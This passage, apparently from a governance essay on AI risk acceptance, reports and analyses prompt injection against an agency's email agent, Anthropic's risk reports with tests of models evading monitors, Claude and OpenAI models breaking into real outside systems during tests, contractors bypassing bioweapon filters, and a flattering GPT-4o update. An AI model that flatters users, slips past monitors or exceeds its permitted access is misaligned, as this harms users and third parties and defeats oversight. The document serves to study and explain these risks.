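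In the benefits agency's case, a software firm then builds the email assistant and connects it to the claimants' files. Giving it that access may be the most important choice in the chain, because a successful prompt injection can do little harm if the model has access to little. The firm may still see the remaining risk as a property of the model, and therefore as the model company's responsibility.

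The agency's security chief buys the assistant. In a US federal agency, an authorising official would have to sign off on its security. The contract may settle who pays if something goes wrong. Suppose it caps the software firm's liability at one year's fees, which are $40,000, and an attack exposes the bank details of 5,000 people. If putting this right costs $200 per person, the total is $1 million, and the agency pays $960,000 of it. By signing the contract, the security chief accepted the risk of that loss for the agency, perhaps without calculating it.

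The caseworker is the last person asked to accept the risk. When the agent tries to send a message, a box may appear asking her to allow it. Unlike the security chief, who has seen a success rate and perhaps a contract, she sees only an address and a few lines of text. She can't see the hidden instructions, and nobody has told her what a malicious request would look like. If she clicks "allow" on a malicious request, the log will record that she approved the theft. Her position is much like that of Uber's operator, except that she has less chance of spotting the danger.

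The claimants have not accepted this risk. They did not choose the agent or sign the contract, and many do not know that software reads their emails. Even a claimant who has never emailed the agency could have her bank details exposed because of a message from a stranger.

### Permission prompts and defaults

Suppose the agent asks each caseworker for permission 50 times a day, and one request in 20,000 is malicious. A caseworker will see a malicious request about once every 400 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. The research that the NTSB cited after the Uber crash suggests that she will be reading requests less carefully by then.

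The agency would learn more about how carefully caseworkers review requests by planting malicious ones and measuring the share they refuse than by logging how often they approve. Nearly every request deserves approval, so even careful caseworkers would approve nearly all of them.

Confirmation prompts can still help, partly because they make the agent stop. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask the user first. The tests measured the models' own mistakes, not their resistance to hidden instructions. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for the more careful GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.5%, so having the agent ask before it spends money does not make a claimant's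 bank details much safer.

Companies have begun to make many of these decisions without the user. When Anthropic launched its browser agent as a pilot in August 2025, the agent asked users before risky actions such as purchases. Anthropic advised against letting the agent act without asking, a mode in which attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time even with safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this a "catastrophic failure rate". A year later, Anthropic made automatic approval the default, though users can switch it off. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action against the user's request and blocks it if the two don't match. In tests with both this check and the scan for malicious text, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against another model, Fable 5. Anthropic rated all the successful attacks as low in severity.

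An automatic check may well be safer than a caseworker who has clicked "allow" ten thousand times, and it spares her the blame for a decision she could not really make. But it shifts acceptance of the risk from the person who approved each risky action under the old default to the customer, who now accepts all of them in advance by leaving a setting alone and may never have noticed it.

OpenAI hopes that people will eventually trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. *Accountable partial understanding* finds this comparison incomplete because a colleague who approves something can answer questions about it later and may face discipline. When an agent approves something, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility to someone. If the agency uses automatic approval, it should name who chose the setting and who will review the actions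 it allowed.

### Should customers decide for themselves?

Customers know how much they could lose, which a model company can't know. A translator who uses an agent to look up words on public websites, without logging in to anything, has little to lose, while the benefits agency has a great deal. A single rule for both would be too strict for the translator or too lax for the agency. Customers can also change the risk themselves. For instance, an administrator can restrict Anthropic's browser agent to approved websites. Anthropic's published results are detailed enough for a specialist to use.

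But most customers are not specialists, and even specialists misjudge this weakness. David C has noticed that many people with experience in web security assume prompt injection works like SQL injection, which would lead them to expect a complete fix. A buyer would also have to know which model the product currently uses, which safeguards are on, and how good the testers were, and few security chiefs have time to find out. Even a well-informed agency is deciding whether to put other people's bank details at risk.

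Customers should be free to take this risk with their own data, but sellers should make the safest settings the default, because many customers will never change them. When the data belongs to other people, a low attack success rate is not enough to justify taking the risk, because the rate could be twelve times higher after the next round of tests.

The NCSC advises developers to assume that a successful attacker can do anything the agent can do. The agency's director can apply this advice without knowing how often attacks succeed. If the agent can open every claimant's file and send email, she should ask whether the agency could tolerate a criminal with the same access, which it plainly could not.

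David C recommends that while an agent is reading someone's text, it should have no more access than that person has. The rule comes from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer. An agent answering a claimant's email could then open only her file. Ordinary software can enforce this limit however badly the model behaves. The agent would be less useful, because it could no longer compare files to spot duplicate claims while answering email. But a successful attack would expose one person's details instead of 5,000 people's, and the director could decide whether to accept that.

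## Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 to 2026

Before the benefits agency's director decides what an AI agent may open, the company that made the model has decided that it is safe enough to sell. Anthropic publishes its reasons. Since October 2025 it has released several reports on whether its Claude models could contribute to a catastrophe, and it sums up each risk in a label such as "very low". In August 2026 it raised one of these labels to "low" and admitted that another, published in February, had been too favourable.

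### From "very low" to "low"

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run. It assessed the risk that a Claude model would, on its own initiative, do something that helped to cause a later catastrophe. For example, a model that writes much of an AI company's code could distort the results of safety research or plant a hidden weakness in the company's systems. The work took six months and needed information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025).

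Anthropic has rated this risk repeatedly since then, first calling it sabotage and later "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended.

| Published | Most capable model covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
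| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally | "low" |

The February wording comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first to cover all the company's models and four kinds of catastrophe. The April wording is the most informative of the four because it states that the risk had grown. Anthropic added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Readers who followed only the label would have missed this, because it was "very low" three times in a row.

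### What the labels measure

In the summary of its February report, Anthropic gives no probability for any label, but it does indicate the scale of the harm. For sabotage, it worries about acts that would greatly increase the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by half. Suppose that chance is 2%, so that such an act would raise it to 3%. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing the act then adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a catastrophe. A model with a 1 in 20 chance adds 1 in 2,000. Many people would call both added risks "very low", although the second is 50 times the first.

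Anthropic also uses the labels loosely. Its February summary rates three of the four risks as some form of "very low", then describes all four as "low". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the pilot report and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "low", apparently without meaning to dispute "very low" (METR, 2025). Yet when Anthropic itself went from "very low" to "low" in August, the change made headlines, such as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

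Anthropic could ask each person who chose between "very low" and "low" for a probability, and publish the range. The numbers would be partly guesses, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, but these people must have had some difference between the labels in mind. Experiments on verbal labels suggest that the range would be wide, and the chief executive ought to know that before he accepts the risk.

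### How the August argument works

The August report runs to 186 pages, and its argument about misalignment is more formal than the earlier ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, goes through it claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards do not prevent, which is residual risk under another name. For each kind of misalignment, it multiplies three factors:

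risk = likelihood × harm if it occurs × share of that harm the safeguards fail to stop

It then rates the factors in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, in a wide range of situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Low (combined with harm) | Low (combined with likelihood) | Low |

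The method is useful because it shows reasoning that a single label would hide. In the first row, Anthropic acknowledges that its models sometimes misbehave, but argues that the known misbehaviour does little harm and that its safeguards would catch most of what mattered.

The multiplication is just a definition, as Mowshowitz points out, so the result depends on the estimates. Most of them rely on one claim, that the models cannot do much in secret. If that is true, Anthropic's failure to observe severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. If it is false, that evidence is much weaker, and all three factors could be higher than Anthropic thinks. The company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

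Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Measure harm as a share of the worst case, and suppose that each factor is 10% if the claim is true. The risk is then 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1% of the worst case. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the claim is false, and that each factor would then be 50%, which makes the risk 12.5%. The overall figure is:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 12.5% ≈ 0.7%

This is seven times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the small chance that the claim is false. The experts' confidence in the claim is therefore the most useful thing an executive could learn from the report.

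Anthropic tests this claim by giving a model a secret task while another model monitors it. In September it reported that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, went unnoticed in up to 22% of attempts on one such test. Mythos Preview had gone unnoticed in 15% against the weaker monitor in use when that model was released. Anthropic concluded that the claim was not significantly weaker than before. That is reasonable for harm that takes several steps, because a model with a 22% chance of hiding each step would hide three independent steps only about 1% of the time. It is less reassuring if one hidden code change would be enough to cause harm.

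Anthropic also lists eight ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or corrupting the training data of its successors. Anthropic argues that the list is sufficient, but Mowshowitz disagrees, because preparing for eight foreseen dangers shows little about how a company would handle an unforeseen one. He is right that the list can't be proved complete, but this is true of every safety analysis, and publishing the list at least lets outsiders point out dangers it omits.

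Anthropic raised the label to "low" because Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, not because of these estimates. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz thinks rounding up was correct, and it was, because such a surprise is a reason to trust the whole analysis less. But a reader who sees only "low" may assume Anthropic thinks the models have become more dangerous, when the company mainly became less sure of its own judgment.

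### Who accepts the risk

Anthropic's rules for approving these reports are in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July:

1. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff comment on its weaknesses, and usually some trusted outsiders do too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, receive the draft with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models.
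4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors.
5. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the report as well.

This is clearer than what most AI companies publish. Two identifiable people accept the risk, having received their colleagues' objections. The engineers' objection to launching Challenger never reached NASA's top officials, whereas under Anthropic's rules the board and the trust would receive a similar objection in writing, though possibly only after the decision.

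But the procedure has gaps. The policy does not explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. Anthropic also publishes a risk report only every three to six months, and the report covers models that are already in use. Axios reported that by August staff were using Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding and other work. The officer separately approves decisions to develop or release models in advance, but the full argument, with comments and a rating for every risk, may not appear until the company has been running the risk for months.

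The fifth step resembles the US military's rule that larger risks need a more senior signature, and it has the same weak point. Anthropic must publish its marginal argument in detail if it judges that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high. While it rates the risks as "low", it has little need for such an argument, and the decision stays with the chief executive and the officer. The policy does not define the boundary between "low" and "high", and it makes the officer responsible for interpreting unclear rules. One of the two people whose authority the rule limits would therefore help decide when it applies.

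### The end of the unilateral promise

The fifth step exists because Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. In earlier versions, it promised to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. In version 3.0, it replaced that promise with a plan that it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do, and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

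Anthropic argues that what matters to the world is the total risk from AI, which depends on several companies. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

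This argument has some merit. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and one of them withdraws. If its customers move to the other four, the public is no safer, and it may be less safe if those four are more careless. A promise that a company would abandon as soon as it became expensive is also worth little, and it may be more honest to drop it beforehand.

But all five companies can make this argument about one another, so the total risk can keep growing even though no one accepted it. This is the problem of many hands, with companies in place of officials. The argument also depends on a company's prediction about its competitors, and the company earns money if that prediction is pessimistic.

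Mowshowitz has a related objection about commitments in general. He writes that the original idea of such policies was for a company to agree in advance to do one thing if another happened. He wants companies to keep to their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons why it shouldn't. He accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one, but he wants this to be much harder than it is now.

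Anthropic still makes two conditional promises. If it has a model capable of automating its own research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match them or wait until it can. Both promises depend on good information about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack, so they may almost never apply.

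The most valuable part of the new policy is probably Anthropic's promise to disclose when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk others already pose. If Anthropic relies on the argument that the added risk is small, it must also explain how it compares with its competitors, what good its continued work does, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A company could meet all these requirements and still release a dangerous model, but the public and legislators would have its written statement that the risk was high.

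In the February report, "absolute" risk means the risk the world would face if every AI developer had models and practices like Anthropic's, but in the policy it means the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards. If ten similar companies each posed an independent 1% risk, the first definition would give about 10% and the second 1%.

### What METR found

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's work several times. It broadly agreed with the pilot report in 2025, but thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the report's tests might not reveal. It considered this unlikely because the model's abilities were limited. That reason weakens as models become more capable, and the August argument also depends on models being unable to hide much.

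METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research, which covers the risk that AI speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power or leads to other dangers. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence for it.

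Staff surveys are an unreliable basis for such a rating. In another survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company estimated that it less than doubled overall progress. These measure different things, but METR suspects that the staff overestimated. Such an error would make the risk look larger than it is, but a method that can be so far off also gives little reason for confidence that the risk is low.

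METR's reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It advised people to read the first. Publishing both is good practice because a final version alone doesn't show the public how much the company had to correct.

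Such reviews remain mostly voluntary. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the report's public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the AI research threshold, and it has changed the definition of that threshold twice since version 3.0. In July it specified that a dramatic contribution from AI would not count if other factors kept the overall pace of progress from increasing. The trust can also demand an outside review, but it had not done so for the August report.

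Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The old version applied to AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them. Since May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute" for rare human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accepts in its August report that its models may significantly help such people but finds that they do not meet the new definition. The models may therefore already have met the old threshold.

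Anthropic says the new wording fits the real danger better. This may be true, since a chatbot that saves an expert an afternoon of work does not pose the same threat as one that replaces the expert. But an acceptance criterion works only if it stays in place when a model approaches it. The chief executive and the officer, who accept the risk, also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Such changes would be more credible if any looser threshold required the trust's consent and applied only to future models.

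### Eleven months without filters

The most serious correction in August concerned known biological weapons. Since May 2025 Anthropic has run its stronger models with filters, called classifiers, that block requests for help with such weapons. For the first eleven months, the filters did not work on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked, so nobody at Anthropic received a warning.

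Outside firms had hired these contractors, and many of the firms did not screen people well enough to stop even an amateur who wanted to build a weapon. Anthropic thinks that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job as a "red-teamer", someone who tries to get harmful answers out of the model.

Once it had discovered the gap, Anthropic had another Claude model scan everything the contractors had written. The Next Web gives the results:

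| Conversations flagged as high risk | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Others | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most conversations were short. That is probably right. But red-teaming was the job Anthropic thought an attacker could have obtained, and dangerous questions look normal in that job. If the 30 conversations staff read came from the 378 that the scan flagged, the 378 could still include about 35 bad ones. Reading the other 348 would take a few people perhaps a week, which seems worthwhile when the subject is biological weapons.

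In February, Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" and listed the filters first among its safeguards. It now says that the February report did not consider the contractor platforms, and has changed its rating for that period to "low". The absence of known harm does not make the original rating right, any more than it did with the shuttle's O-rings. The executives who approved the February report accepted the risk as it would be with working filters, but the filters were off for 50,000 people.

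Anthropic learned of a second failure from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took the model itself or any customer data.

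Anthropic correctly concluded from the first failure that similar problems were more likely to exist, because the failure gave some evidence of how well the company spots its own risks. The same reasoning should lower confidence in ratings unrelated to biology, since a similar setting could be silently disabling a safeguard there.

### Claude models in other people's systems

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, which ran in another company's test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake connected that environment to the internet. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Claude had been told that there was no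 internet access and given no limits on which systems it could enter, so it treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case from its own tests, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions online. Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026) describes how an agent in the institute's tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models created fake online identities to get into secure systems. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of the UK case when it published its August rating.

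By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident of its own. The company concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but did not try to hide what they did.

That last finding supports part of the earlier ratings. Anthropic worries most about a model that secretly pursues its own aims, but these models pursued the aim they had been given, and anyone who read the records could have seen it. However, nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time. The company found the first three cases in a large review of old tests, which it began after a similar incident at OpenAI. Mowshowitz therefore doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice if a model did something seriously wrong.

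The doubt is justified, but more so for work outside Anthropic than inside it. Anthropic's argument depends mostly on how closely it monitors Claude inside the company, and these tests ran in another firm's environment. Like the contractor platforms, the incidents show that Anthropic's models were working in places where nobody was watching for trouble, but they do not show that the internal monitoring is bad.

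It is also hard to tell how often the models behave like this. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000. But a model can only break into a real system if it is connected to one. If 1,000 of those runs had internet access, the rate among them was 0.3%, and if only 100 did, it was 3%. Members of the US Congress asked about the incidents in August, and Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about the period, models and kinds of test that the 141,006 runs covered.

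The dates of the break-ins matter for the earlier ratings too. If any happened before February, Anthropic called the risk "very low" while it already held records that would have made it hesitate. Anthropic corrected its February rating for biological weapons when it learned that a safeguard had been off. By the same standard, it should publish the dates and say whether they change the February rating for sabotage.

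### Candour, and who does the grading

Anthropic published most of this voluntarily. No law required it to count the contractors' messages or downgrade its assessment of its own February report. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but now thinks he was wrong. He had expected mistakes at least this bad, but had not expected the company to reveal them. Unlike Cruise, which lost its permit after showing a video without explaining it, Anthropic stated what had gone wrong, how long it lasted and how many people were involved.

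Critics who treat every disclosure as a scandal may lead other companies to disclose less. If only one developer looks for gaps in its filters and reports them, it will appear to be the only one with gaps. Anthropic says it published these failures partly so that others would check for the same problems, and the public should be more worried about a company that has reported none.

The objection is that Anthropic builds the models, writes the assessment, chooses the label, accepts the risk and decides what to remove from the public version. This is a problem even if Anthropic is honest. It presumably believed its February assessment that the biological weapons risk was "very low but not negligible", but the assessment was wrong because nobody had thought of the contractor platforms. An outsider might have asked who could use the models without filters. Outsiders also helped uncover several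 of the failures: a tip exposed the stolen access, an incident at OpenAI prompted the review of old tests, and the UK institute found its case itself.

In one unusual check, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model noted its own conflict of interest and called the section candid on the whole, but wrote that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had removed an incident that was among the most informative about the models' behaviour, and suggested publishing a less detailed account of it. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but, for lack of time, did not act on all of them before releasing the report.

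A Claude model can't independently review whether Claude models are safe, because if the models did hide things, this review would be one of the places to do it. The review is still useful for searching far more internal material than a person could read in a day. It also revealed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the rating, which the public would otherwise not have known. The report itself should describe that disagreement and the reasons on each side, because a disputed "low" rating calls for a different amount of caution than a unanimous one.

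OpenAI has begun to require safety cases of its own, so the question of who should check such arguments will not concern Anthropic alone. Anthropic already has a way to get its arguments checked. Under its policy, the trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers would see almost everything that the public version leaves out, and Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. The trust could start by asking for a review of the claim that the models cannot do much in secret, since so much of the August rating depends on it.

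## OpenAI: the GPT-4o update of 2025 and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI has often rewritten its rules for approving models after something went wrong. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then withdrew the update within days. In July 2026 its models broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI then paused parts of its training and began asking for a written safety argument before training could continue.

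### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot at the time. It agreed with people far too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT wrote some, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

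About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published two post-mortems. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited the flattery.

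The company had checked the update in several ways before launch:

| Check | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Tests required before release | None measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on trials by expert testers | The model "felt" slightly off, and some testers disliked its changed tone and style |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |

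OpenAI then had to decide whether the good numbers justified launching despite the testers' unease. "We decided to launch", OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem, which doesn't name who made the decision. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should. Staff changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

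OpenAI also promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations, because it had released this one with little explanation. These are good changes, but the post-mortem does not give the job title of whoever must approve the behaviour.

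### Why the testers lost the argument

The user trial could not have caught this fault. People often like being flattered, so a sycophantic model should do well in a test of whether people like it. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on the same kind of approval, so the good result showed that the training had worked but was little evidence of whether the model was telling people what they wanted to hear.

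Testers' vague unease can be much better evidence of a problem than a precise result from a user trial, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one update in five is seriously sycophantic. Users like 90% of the sycophantic updates and 80% of the others, while testers feel uneasy about 60% of the sycophantic ones and 20% of the others. If the two signals are independent, a good user trial raises the chance of a problem only from 20% to 22%, and the testers' unease then raises it to 46%.

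But the testers' feeling that the model seemed "off" was harder to defend in a meeting than a number, which a manager could show to colleagues to justify delaying a launch. A manager who cited the feeling would have to explain what was off. The Challenger engineer who could say only that cold was "away from goodness" had the same difficulty. The testers also had no rule to support them. OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance but had not made them part of the launch process, and it used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

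OpenAI had some reason to launch the update. Testers with strong views about tone will dislike many updates, and a company that waits until all of them are happy may never release anything. OpenAI could also reverse the update quickly, as it did, although a rollback does nothing for someone who acted on the chatbot's advice over the weekend. A better choice than launching to everyone or cancelling would have been to hold the update for a week, ask the testers to describe what bothered them, and write a test for it.

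Later reporting makes the decision look worse. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times in November 2025 that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour had found this version too eager to validate people and had discussed the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts may describe different groups of testers, but if the newspaper is right, the decision-makers had more evidence than a vague feeling. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that users who got the new version were more likely to return each day, which gave the company a commercial reason to trust the favourable result.

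Court filings have added little about the decision to release the 2025 update. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week before it launched the original GPT-4o in May 2024. Their allegation concerns an earlier decision and does not show who approved the update.

### The formal path to a decision

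OpenAI had a formal procedure for accepting risk in April 2025, but it did not cover flattery. The Preparedness Framework, which the company first published in December 2023 and revised ten days before the GPT-4o update, deals only with "severe" harm: the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The revision also removed persuasion from the list of dangers that OpenAI formally tracks. For the dangers that remain, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, the 2025 version sets out this path:

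1. Staff test whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation.
3. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision, which expressly includes accepting any residual risk.
4. The Safety and Security Committee of the board can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

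The roles are clearly divided, with the group advising, the chief executive accepting the risk, and the board checking him. But he can reject the group's advice, and his designate could be almost anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that such documents are better understood as internal tools than as a basis for holding a company to account, because their discretionary language limits what a regulator can verify.

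In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its own practice (OpenAI, 2026). The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under that law but would fall well short of "severe" in the Preparedness Framework, so an executive who hears that a model poses no severe risk needs to ask which document the speaker means.

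The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a given danger if another developer releases a system that has High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

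The argument is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone. That may sometimes be true, but suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 60% and still be more protective than the rival, but eight times as many attempts to misuse its model would succeed. The condition about overall risk should prevent this unless attackers have easy access to the rival's model, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Anthropic, by comparison, requires its board and an outside trust to approve a report that relies heavily on such an argument.

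OpenAI has since proposed a way to make the clause less necessary. It wants developers to agree on shared thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify where the thresholds would be or how a developer would show that its safeguards are adequate.

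### What the board committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safeguards and halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. On safety matters, the directors of the business must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI therefore says that the nonprofit remains in charge and can stop a dangerous model.

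Not For Private Gain, a coalition of former employees, lawyers and academics, had campaigned against the restructuring. It argued in letters to the two attorneys general in 2025 that the nonprofit already had direct control of the business and a duty to put its mission first. The coalition feared that under the new structure, directors would balance the mission against investors' interests, and the nonprofit would keep little more than the power to choose those directors.

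The October agreement partly addresses this by giving the committee an explicit power to halt a release, which is much stronger than a right to receive reports. However, when the arrangement began, every foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the board of the business, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves. The committee also depends on the company to tell it what has gone wrong, so it cannot halt a release over a warning that executives don't pass on.

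### The Hugging Face incident and the "Critical" rating

Two employees emailed such a warning to top executives months before the incident of July 2026. The executives told them that tests had to move as fast as possible so that models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Business Standard's edition of the story adds that the employees were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

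In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards reduced so that it could measure those skills fully. The models got out of the test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI's procedure focused on whether a model was safe to release, but here the harm came from a model that had not been released. Hugging Face bore the risk, had no say in the test and stood to gain nothing from it. The executives who told the employees to hurry had in effect accepted a risk on Hugging Face's behalf, though there is no sign that any of them wrote this down or saw it that way.

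Accounts also differ on who was left to advise them. The Financial Times reported that in the same month OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reorganisation would not necessarily weaken the advice, but outsiders can hardly tell whether this one did.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the cyber capabilities of Astra, its next major model. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before the announcement. OpenAI paused internal work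 on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's framework required it to slow down until it had suitable safeguards.

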